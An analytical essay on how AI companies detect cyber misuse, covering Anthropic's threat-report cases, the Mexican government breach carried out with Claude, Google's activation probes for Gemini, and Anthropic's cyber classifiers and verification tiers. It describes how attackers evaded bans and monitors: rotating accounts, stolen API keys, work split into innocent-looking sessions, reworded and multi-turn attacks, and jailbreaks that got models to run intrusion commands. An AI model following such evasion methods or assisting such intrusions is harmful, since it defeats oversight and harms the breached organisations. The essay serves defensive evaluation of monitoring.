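Attackers who are blocked may also switch to a weaker model. In one of the report's biology cases, classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked a bird flu researcher, so the researcher spent weeks working with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argues that this greatly reduced the help the researcher got. That may be less reassuring for hacking, because the groups in the table did so much with models weaker than Fable and Mythos. If Anthropic had set a threshold that only those two models reached, and monitored only them,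 it would have missed every cyber case in the report.

### Why a ban may not last

Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the banned cyber groups came back. It says it took measures to detect further misuse by the ShinyHunters affiliates and added monitoring for GTG-10007, so it evidently thought these groups might return.

The same report also describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the platform's operator in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. One person running an influence operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Bans are less effective when accounts are easy to replace, and the company may not recognise a returning user.

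Bans are even less effective against attackers who use stolen access. Customers who build software on Claude identify themselves with an API key, a code Anthropic uses to bill them. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, mixing the attack traffic with the owners' traffic. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. When Anthropic disables a stolen key, it also interrupts an innocent customer's service, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

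Stolen accounts are harder for investigators to spot by comparing them with typical use. A stolen account may have years of normal business use, and most of its traffic may still be normal. Investigators would also need to recognise the attacker's habits across accounts belonging to different owners.

Splitting up the work causes a similar problem. One Iranian malware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. Anthropic says that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the work among smaller sessions. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but by then the developer had a working set of spying tools.

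### A breach that outsiders reported

In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal (2026), the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit had no access to Anthropic's systems. Its researchers found publicly available evidence of the attack, including long conversations with Claude, while trying out new ways to observe hackers online.

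Because the attacker left these records behind, outsiders could count what the model did. Check Point Research reports that the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and the AI ran 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports Gambit's estimate that Claude generated and ran about 75% of the remote hacking activity. This is close to Anthropic's figure for GTG-1002, but here someone other than the AI company holds the evidence.

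Some facts remain in dispute. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Gambit eventually counted nine breached agencies, but Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its networks.

The attack ran for about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests that Gambit found the case first, but Anthropic hasn't said whether its monitors had already flagged the accounts. If they hadn't, Anthropic needs better detection. If they had but nobody followed up, it needs more investigators or a better way of deciding which flags to read first.

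Some of Claude's responses were warning signs. It told the attacker that instructions to delete logs were suspicious in supposedly authorised testing, and it refused some requests even after the attacker had got past its safeguards, which Gambit says took only 40 minutes. A monitor that counted refusals could have flagged this account early. It would also have flagged many honest security testers, so the refusals would have justified a closer look but probably not an immediate ban.

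The attacker also used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attempts that broke its rules, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit said that ChatGPT had given advice on moving through the networks, and that the attacker had used an OpenAI model to produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers. Gambit's claim about the advice conflicts with OpenAI's statement. The reports are easier to explain, because a request to summarise a document can look harmless to a company that doesn't know where the document came from. Neither AI company could see the whole attack in its own records.

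The Mexican breach falls within the period covered by Anthropic's September 2026 report but is not one of the cyber cases described there. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity, so the company may have known about cases that the report omits. Readers therefore can't use the report to count how often outsiders discover misuse before Anthropic does.

### Measuring what the monitor misses

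Threat reports show that people misuse Claude for serious attacks and that Anthropic catches some of these attacks. We can't tell from the reports what share it catches, because they don't include the attacks it misses.

More cases wouldn't show what share of abusive accounts investigators catch. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to study their techniques. Even if these were all the accounts it banned, it could have caught 80% of 1,040 abusive accounts or 5% of 16,640.

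Trends are just as hard to interpret. Medium- and high-risk actors made up 33% of the cases in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, Anthropic may have become better at noticing dangerous ones, or the kinds of cases with enough detail to study may have changed. A change in the mix of caught accounts also can't establish that more attackers are using AI, which is the conclusion Help Net Security reports.

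The bans are more useful for improving a monitor than for measuring how well it works. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, even though the group used about as many techniques as some medium-risk actors. It differed in how it used an AI agent to coordinate them. Anthropic says it updated its classifiers and expanded its probes after the analysis. These changes should help it catch attackers who resemble those it has already caught, but they may do little to catch those who have been working differently all along.

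Cases that outsiders find could be used to estimate the share of hacking campaigns that Anthropic misses. Suppose that security firms, without Anthropic's help, uncovered 20 campaigns that used Claude, and that Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind 12 of them. This would suggest that Anthropic catches roughly 60% of such campaigns. The estimate would probably be too high, because outsiders tend to find careless attackers, who may also be easier for Anthropic to catch, but it would be better than none. To make it possible, Anthropic would have to publish how many cases outsiders reported first and how many of those it had already acted on.

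The time to detection would show whether monitoring is fast enough to matter. It is best measured in two parts, from the first harmful request to the first flag, and from that flag to the ban. A long delay before the flag suggests a weak monitor, and a long delay after it suggests slow investigation. For GTG-1002, Anthropic has published only that it investigated for ten days and banned accounts during that time.

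Anthropic could also report how much of the harm came before the first flag, between the flag and the ban, and after the ban. At present it mostly gives totals for a whole campaign. If an attacker breached 14 organisations, it matters a great deal whether the first flag came at the second or the fourteenth. The company can't see everything that happens outside Claude, so it would need victims' help to establish the dates.

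One measure of how well bans work would be the share of banned attackers whom Anthropic finds using Claude again within a set period, such as 90 days. This share would include only the returns that Anthropic detects, so a low figure could mean that bans work or that returning attackers hide well. Better monitoring could also raise the figure.

Anthropic might reasonably worry that attackers would use such figures to plan around its monitoring. From an exact detection time for a particular kind of attack, they could learn how long they have. But a median over many cases, published every six months, would reveal much less, and attackers can already learn a good deal from the company's case reports about what it noticed.

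## Google's probes for detecting cyber attacks in Gemini

Account investigations are too slow to stop the fastest attackers, so companies also check requests as they arrive. Google's checks for Gemini, its family of language models, include probes, which read the model's activations instead of its text. Kramár and colleagues built and tested a range of probes to catch users who ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber attacks. Their findings informed the probes Google runs in customer-facing versions of Gemini. Google has a capability threshold for cyber attacks, but Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold.

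The main advantage of a probe is its low cost. Having a second language model read every request could double the cost of serving each request if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses numbers that the monitored model already computes, and the researchers estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

### How a probe reaches a decision

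A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation, and revises the list layer by layer. The activation of a token also reflects the text before it, so the word "exploit" produces different numbers in a history lesson and in a request to break into a server. A probe uses these numbers in four steps:

1. It takes the activation of every token in the request from a layer halfway through the model.
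2. It gives each token a score. The simplest probes multiply the activation by a set of learned weights. The others first pass it through a small neural network.
3. It combines the token scores into one number for the whole request.
4. It compares that number with a cutoff, and if the number is higher, the company can block the answer or take some other measure. (Researchers call the cutoff a decision threshold, which has nothing to do with a capability threshold.)

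The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them. For a request of $n$ tokens, where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ and $w$ is the set of learned weights, the mean-pooled linear probe computes

$$f_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

The researchers trained their probes on a small set of 3,175 labelled examples, adjusting the weights to make the scores match the labels. Because the result depends partly on the random numbers that training starts from, they trained each design from 100 different starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. This helped much less than choosing a better design. The difference in error between typical versions of the best design and of the mean-pooled linear probe was more than 13 times the median gain from picking a good starting point.

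### Finding a few harmful tokens in a long input

Averaging works badly on long inputs. Suppose that each harmless token scores −1, each harmful token scores 5, and the cutoff is 0. A request of 20 tokens, ten of them harmful, has an average of 2, so the probe flags it. If the same ten harmful tokens sit in an input of 10,000 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{10 \times 5 - 9{,}990 \times 1}{10{,}000} = -0.994$$

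This is almost the same as the −1 the input would get without the attack, so the probe doesn't flag it. But the highest token score is still 5, so a probe that used the maximum would flag both inputs.

Kramár and colleagues call their version of this idea MultiMax. It has several sets of weights, called heads, and each head can learn to look for a different sign of an attack. If $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after it has passed through the small neural network, and $v_h$ is the set of weights for head $h$, the probe computes

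$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{1 \le j \le n} v_h^{\top}y_j$$

Each head finds its own highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maximums.

The results on long attacks match the example. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of them, and a MultiMax probe missed 0.4%. But the MultiMax probe flagged 7.76% of long, ordinary coding requests, while the linear probe flagged 0.5%. A version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%.

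Using the maximum token score is prone to false alarms on long inputs because a single odd token is enough to cause one. If one harmless token in a million scores above the cutoff by chance, a harmless request of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, slightly below the average length of the long requests in the test, the chance is about 59%.

The probe the researchers selected for further study is a compromise. It averages the scores within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of those averages. In the example, a run with one odd token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 averages −0.4, which is below the cutoff, while a run of ten harmful tokens still averages 5. The real probe gives some tokens in each run more weight than others. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long, ordinary coding requests.

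The researchers also tried training an attention probe on long inputs. This type of probe takes a weighted average over the whole input and learns how much weight to give each token. When trained only on short inputs, it missed 87.88% of long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless requests. The paper elsewhere describes this design as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but its results show the opposite. Adding long inputs to the training data reduced the share of missed attacks to 1.34%, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe came close to this result without being trained on any long inputs.

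The researchers constructed the test's long attacks by surrounding short harmful requests with code from public repositories. They put each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so the harmful text was always in one place, which is the case that a maximum or a ten-token run handles best. The test didn't measure how well the probe detects harm that comes from combining harmless-looking passages that are far apart.

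### Testing on data unlike the training data

A classifier often does worse in use than in training because real inputs differ from the ones it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. To measure this, the researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The ordinary requests in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. None of the ordinary requests in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the cutoff, involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. The researchers also held back long inputs, known jailbreaks and reworded attacks until the test. No prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets.

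The table compares the mean-pooled linear probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Test set | Kind of data used in training? | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | | |
| Short coding requests | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding requests | No | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
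| Short security questions | Yes | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | Yes | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | No | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Reworded attacks | No | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
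| **Weighted error** | | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last row is easy to misread. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Their published totals fit a calculation that averages the rates within each of these three kinds and then weights the averages:

$$\text{error} = \frac{50 \times \text{ordinary false alarms} + 2 \times \text{security false alarms} + 5 \times \text{missed attacks}}{57}$$

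For Flash, the three averages are 0.5%, 16.88% and 11.51%, which give a weighted total of 2.04%. The selected probe's total is 2.64%, but it missed about 16.5% of attacks, averaged over the five kinds. Its total is low because ordinary requests carry most of the weight and the probe rarely flags them.

The weights also affect which monitor has the lowest error. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have the two lowest errors. The claim fits an earlier set of weights, in which missed attacks counted for 1 instead of 5. With those weights, the selected probe design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The researchers abandoned the earlier weights because they led to extremely high miss rates. The design selected under them flagged only 0.21% of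 short coding requests, but it missed 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of reworded ones.

I don't think either set of weights is wrong. A company that blocks every flagged request has good reason to care most about false alarms, while one that only logs them for later analysis can tolerate many more. But a claim that a probe using little compute beats a language model means little unless the reader knows which weights were used.

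The probes had difficulty with multi-turn attacks, which began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.25% of these attacks in the test, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. This may be partly because the training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks. Another probe, which uses the highest running average of token scores, missed only 5.41%. However, it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations, so it was mostly reacting to the subject.

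Some of these test sets were probably very small. All the published rates for harmless multi-turn conversations correspond to whole numbers of conversations out of 61, so the difference between the selected probe's 11.48% and Flash's 19.67% may be seven false alarms against twelve. The comparison on known jailbreaks is more reliable because that set had about 17,000 prompts, which the researchers made by applying a list of public jailbreaks to their short attacks. They write that every method missed at least 1% of even these prompts. One probe in their results missed 0.8%, but it also flagged 43.97% of long coding requests, which would make it useless in practice.

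### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is most likely to be wrong when its score is close to the cutoff. A cascade makes use of this by having two cutoffs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and sending the requests that score between them to a language model:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

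If the cutoffs were −2 and 3, for example, the company would allow a request that scored −4, flag one that scored 5, and send one that scored 1 to the language model. Moving the cutoffs further apart sends more requests to the language model, which costs more.

With Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. This is possible because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. Flash corrects some of the probe's errors near the cutoff, and the probe decides the cases with scores far from the cutoff, including some that Flash would have got wrong. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash made the results worse.

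Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. They say the cascade sends 8% of requests to Flash at the setting with the lowest error, though an appendix puts the share at about 3%. If all requests cost the same to check, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, and cutting the cost to a fiftieth would mean sending only 2%. The fiftieth may therefore describe a cheaper setting that still beats Flash, but the saving is large on any of these figures.

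The gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost savings. The margins of error for most settings overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings from a plot of the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are. They don't consider this choice a problem because they varied only one parameter. They also say the cascade has a lower false negative rate than Flash, but the plot they cite shows the weighted error, so it doesn't establish how many attacks the cascade misses.

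As a second check, Flash did better than the bigger Pro model at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Pro flagged less often, missing 16.01% of short attacks but raising false alarms on only 6.71% of harmless security questions. Eight other prompts for the language models didn't help much. Some reduced false alarms and others reduced missed attacks, but none did better than the original prompt on both.

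In a cascade, Flash never sees requests that the probe scores below the lower cutoff, and the weighted error doesn't show this weakness. Flash did much better than the probe on reworded attacks, but it can't catch one if the rewording brings the probe's score below that cutoff. To guard against this, a company could also send Flash a random sample of the low-scoring requests, which would at least show how often the probe scores attacks as clearly harmless.

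Choosing cutoffs at random can also make a monitor easier to evade. Suppose a company has the budget to send 5% of its requests to Flash but has good cutoffs only for 3% and 8%. It could use the 3% cutoffs on a random 60% of requests and the 8% cutoffs on the rest, which averages 5%. The researchers point out that an attacker could then resend the same request until it got the more favourable cutoffs, so they prefer fixed cutoffs.

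Anthropic has worked on the same combination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe flags exchanges for a second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a small classifier.

### When almost every request is harmless

Second checks that take little compute are important because attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its monitor detects 95% of the malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are malicious.

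In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is malicious, the monitor detects a share $d$ of those, and its false positive rate is $q$, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)q}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, improving detection hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 malicious requests, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the share to almost 9%.

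Suppose the company then runs a second, more careful check on everything the monitor flagged, and this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags are right. The second check runs on only about 0.1% of the traffic, so it can use an expensive model. But it misses 95 malicious requests, in addition to the 50 that the monitor missed.

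The second check makes it practical for people to review the flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing the roughly 101,000 flags from the monitor alone would take almost 17,000 hours. Reviewing the 1,855 that remain after the second check would take about 310 hours, which 39 people could do in one eight-hour day. More than half of the users still flagged at that point would have done nothing wrong.

The assumption that the second check keeps only 1% of the false flags may be too optimistic. Many of the harmless requests that the first check flags will be legitimate security work that looks like an attack, and the second check may wrongly flag them too. In Google's test, Flash flagged 14.09% of the harmless security questions. If the second check kept that share of the false flags, about 14,000 would remain, and fewer than 6% of all the remaining flags would be correct.

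Unlike this arrangement, the Google cascade flags the highest-scoring requests without sending them to the language model. That saves money, but nothing corrects the probe when it wrongly gives an honest user's request a very high score. A company could use the Google cascade to decide within seconds which answers to block, then check every flag again before investigating an account.

### Attackers that learn from the monitor

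The reworded attacks came from a more ambitious experiment. Kramár and colleagues first built an automated attacker, a language model that had up to ten turns to get a harmful answer out of Gemini. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They ran it 20 times on each of 100 attack requests.

To find out whether the feedback helped, the researchers compared this attacker with one that repeated its opening attempt. They estimated how often repetition would succeed from the share of the 20 opening attempts that had worked on each request, treating the repeats as independent. Over the 100 requests, repetition did better than feedback for every number of turns above one, so they dropped the feedback and used single rewordings for their test set.

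They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the best, to improve the attacker's instructions. This raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%, but feedback was still no better than repeated attempts. Showing the attacker successes and failures from other runs gave it only a negligible advantage over repetition.

The automated attacker may just have been bad at learning within ten turns, so its results don't show that the monitor gives an attacker little to learn from. AlphaEvolve did learn something from many attempts, and a person who studied a monitor for weeks could learn more.

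An automated judge checked whether each reworded attack still led to a harmful answer by comparing Gemini's answer with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted only if it got past the monitor and Gemini's answer was at least as harmful as the other model's. This strict standard leaves out answers that were somewhat less helpful to an attacker but still useful.

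Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring treated a missing answer as a success. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing answer as a failure. Anyone comparing success rates from automated red teaming, in which software plays the attacker, needs to know how missing answers were scored.

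Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues that considers protecting against such attacks extremely difficult, if not impossible. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, describes 2025 work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. The study treats adaptive attacks and distribution shift as separate problems that a developer should test for before deployment. The Google results support this distinction. A better probe design nearly solved the problem of long inputs, where nobody was trying to fool the probe, but the same probe missed more than two fifths of attacks reworded by a language model.

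I think the probes are still worth running. Many attackers won't adapt, and adapting takes time and risks leaving a record of blocked requests. But a company that used the miss rates in the table to describe its protection against a determined group would be overstating that protection.

### What the probes don't cover

The researchers studied only what users send to Gemini, not its answers. Checking the input lets a company act before the model responds, but some requests look harmless until you see the answer. For example, a user might ask for help with a file whose purpose becomes clear only when the model explains it. The researchers also didn't test whether a probe could raise an alarm partway through an answer.

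Extending the probes from requests to answers should take little extra compute. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can process each new token without going back over the earlier ones. For each head, it stores the current weighted average and the sum of the weights so far, and updates both with each new token. The memory it needs stays the same however long the answer gets. The same method works for the selected probe if it also keeps the scores of the last ten tokens. Finding out whether the probe would detect harmful answers as well as it detects harmful requests would require separate training data and tests.

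A probe on a single conversation would also have trouble detecting an intrusion that the attacker split into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did. The multi-turn tests are the closest to this case, but their conversations became openly malicious at some point, which need not happen in any conversation if the attacker divides the work well.

The paper doesn't report how the probes perform in production, including how many customer requests they flag and how often the flags are right. It also doesn't describe what Google does with flagged requests. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google still uses probes in its newest model, along with other classifiers, fixed text-matching rules and monitors that read the model's reasoning, but keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. The published error rates are for probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and can't be assumed to apply to newer models,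 because each probe is trained on one model's activations and Google has to train and test it again for the next.

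## Anthropic's cyber safeguards from Opus 4.6 onward

Anthropic launched its first cyber probes with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. They measure Claude's activations as it writes its answer, whereas Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on what users send to Gemini. In the eight months after the launch, Anthropic went from monitoring for cyber misuse to blocking it, and then lifted some of the blocks for users it had vetted.

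### The Opus 4.6 probes

Anthropic added the probes because of the new model's cyber capabilities. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some decades old, in open-source software. They gave the model a simulated computer with ordinary analysis tools and no special instructions for using them. An attacker with a paid account could create a similar setup.

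Anthropic reported six new probes for tracking different forms of potential misuse. Carlini and colleagues describe the safeguards at greater length, but they don't name the six forms or give an error rate for any probe.

At launch, flags gave Anthropic's Safeguards team, which identifies and responds to misuse, a new source of leads, but they did not stop Claude from answering. The company said it might later intervene in real time, for example by blocking traffic it judged malicious. *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) lists the ability to block among the new safeguards. But Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards.

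Anthropic warned that blocking would cause "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work", according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). At that point, Anthropic offered affected users only a promise to work with security researchers on problems as they arose.

OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same day. Nolan calls that launch more cautious because OpenAI rated the model "high" for cyber risk under its own framework, delayed full access for developers and reserved the most sensitive uses for vetted professionals.

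### The decision to restrict Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further than OpenAI had when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance. It had also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that outside testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had no active defences, and the model failed on another simulation of industrial equipment.

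Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in every area the policy covers. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it expected the risk to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its most capable model, which is good evidence that it will accept a real cost to limit cyber misuse even when no threshold requires it to. But because the restriction didn't come from a rule, there were no set conditions for ending it. Anthropic said only that its findings would inform the release of future models and their safeguards. Nine weeks later it released a slightly stronger model to the public, with classifiers that it trusted to block the dangerous uses.

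Anthropic's probes did not block any requests from the Mythos Preview partners, so that trusted defenders could make full use of the model. The probes sorted possible misuse into three categories. The first covered acts that are almost never innocent, such as developing a computer worm, the second included developing exploits, and the third covered everyday work such as looking for vulnerabilities. In later models for general release, Anthropic planned to block the first category and many or most requests in the second.

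### Blocking on Opus 4.7 and rerouting on Fable 5

Anthropic began blocking suspected cyber misuse automatically with Opus 4.7. Users soon complained about blocks on harmless work, and the safeguards also missed many attacks in testing. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards and had it try to get several models to complete a set of short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns. It could return to an earlier point and try again after being blocked, and it could break a task into smaller pieces, as GTG-1002 did. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

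Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked. But it doesn't say how many tasks Opus 4.7 would have completed with its safeguards off, so some of the 27% that failed may have done so for other reasons.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was kept for vetted partners. To detect cyber misuse, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The decision to block is then based on the combined outputs of the probe and the classifier.

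To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and kept adding new attacks from its automated attackers. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

The consequence of a flag depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers the request instead, and the user gets a notice about the switch. Developers who build software on Claude get a refusal with a category attached, unless they have arranged for another model to answer.

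Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive, because an honest programmer still gets an answer from a weaker model. It also limits what an attacker can gain from Fable 5. Anthropic concludes that the model gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. This is a modest claim, because the automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of its tasks.

### Cyber tiers outside the scaling policy

Anthropic grades cyber ability in two tiers under its Frontier Compliance Framework. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but it needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts operations entirely by itself, develops new ways to attack, and adapts to stay inside a network. Anthropic uses the tiers to help decide which safeguards it needs before it releases a model broadly.

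Anthropic therefore has a formal cyber threshold, but that threshold didn't lead to Fable 5's blocks. The company placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower tier, and says it chose to add the blocks because the model had done so well in tests. The step up to Tier 2 is large, since Mythos 5 is in Tier 1 even though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, judged it capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it had gained access to them. The model completed one simulated intrusion from start to finish in six out of ten attempts.

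In practice, Anthropic matches its safeguards to ability. Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic therefore adds stronger blocks at some level of ability between Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models. The models' results with safeguards off show that this level would depend heavily on the test used to define it.

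| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing a known vulnerability from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw and using it at least to write to memory | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| ExploitBench: average share of the steps towards a full exploit | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Firefox 147: producing a full working exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |

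The three models score within six percentage points of each other on CyberGym, but Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test. Anthropic could therefore have published a threshold for writing exploits that separated the models that got stronger safeguards from those that didn't. The threshold would have needed replacing soon, because one model already scores 88.4% on the test, which leaves little room to measure improvement in later models. The test also leaves out some of Firefox's real defences, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into an ordinary user's browser.

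### The four categories of use

When it redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension in June, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers distinguish. The categories are based on how much a task helps attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Who benefits | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers, far more than defenders | Writing ransomware | Block it |
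| High-risk dual use | Depends on who does the work and who authorised it | Testing a hospital's network at its request | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Defenders more often than attackers | Testing an encryption protocol for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Defenders, with little or no chance of abuse | Fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified | Allow it |

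The three categories for Mythos Preview depended on how common innocent use was. Anthropic prohibits techniques for avoiding detection because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. They would hardly be prohibited on the basis of innocent use alone, since Anthropic says that defenders use them regularly.

One can express this reasoning as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose that attackers send a share $p$ of the requests for some task. Let $H$ be the extra harm an attacker does with the model's help and $B$ the benefit to an honest user. Blocking the task is worthwhile when

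$$pH > (1-p)B$$

If 5% of the requests come from attackers and the harm is 50 times the benefit, the left side is $2.5B$ and the right side is $0.95B$. The company should block the task even though 95% of the requests come from honest users. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, the left side falls to $0.5B$ and the company should allow the task. Anthropic hasn't published estimates of these quantities, so outsiders can't check how it has classified a particular task.

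$H$ counts only the extra harm, so it depends on what attackers could do without Claude. This explains Anthropic's rule for vulnerabilities on Fable 5. The company tries to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and it treats searches for easier flaws as low-risk. The rule is hard for a classifier to apply, since nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Some searches should also move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a stronger model, even though the requests are the same.

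Later models follow a rule that is easier to apply. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5, but to allow vulnerability discovery in source code, as Opus 5 does. The rule separates source code, the text that programmers write, from compiled binaries, the machine instructions in which much commercial software reaches its customers. A classifier can usually tell the two apart from the content alone.

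The line between source code and binaries is a rough substitute for knowing whether a user has permission. A company normally has the source code of its own programs, while someone attacking another company's product may have only the binary. But anyone, including an attacker, can get the source code of open-source software, which is where Opus 4.6 found its 500 vulnerabilities. And a hospital that wants to check a device it has bought may have only the binary.

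Anthropic's position on malware analysis also seems unsettled. It listed reverse engineering malware (working out what a malicious program does) as a benign use that Fable 5 should allow. By October 2026, it was listing malware analysis among the tasks its classifiers might interrupt, and advising professionals whose work the classifiers blocked to apply for verification.

### The Cyber Verification Program

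For high-risk dual use, Anthropic needs to know about the user as well as the task. It learns this through its Cyber Verification Program, which began with a single level of access. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, which its document *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it unlocks** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
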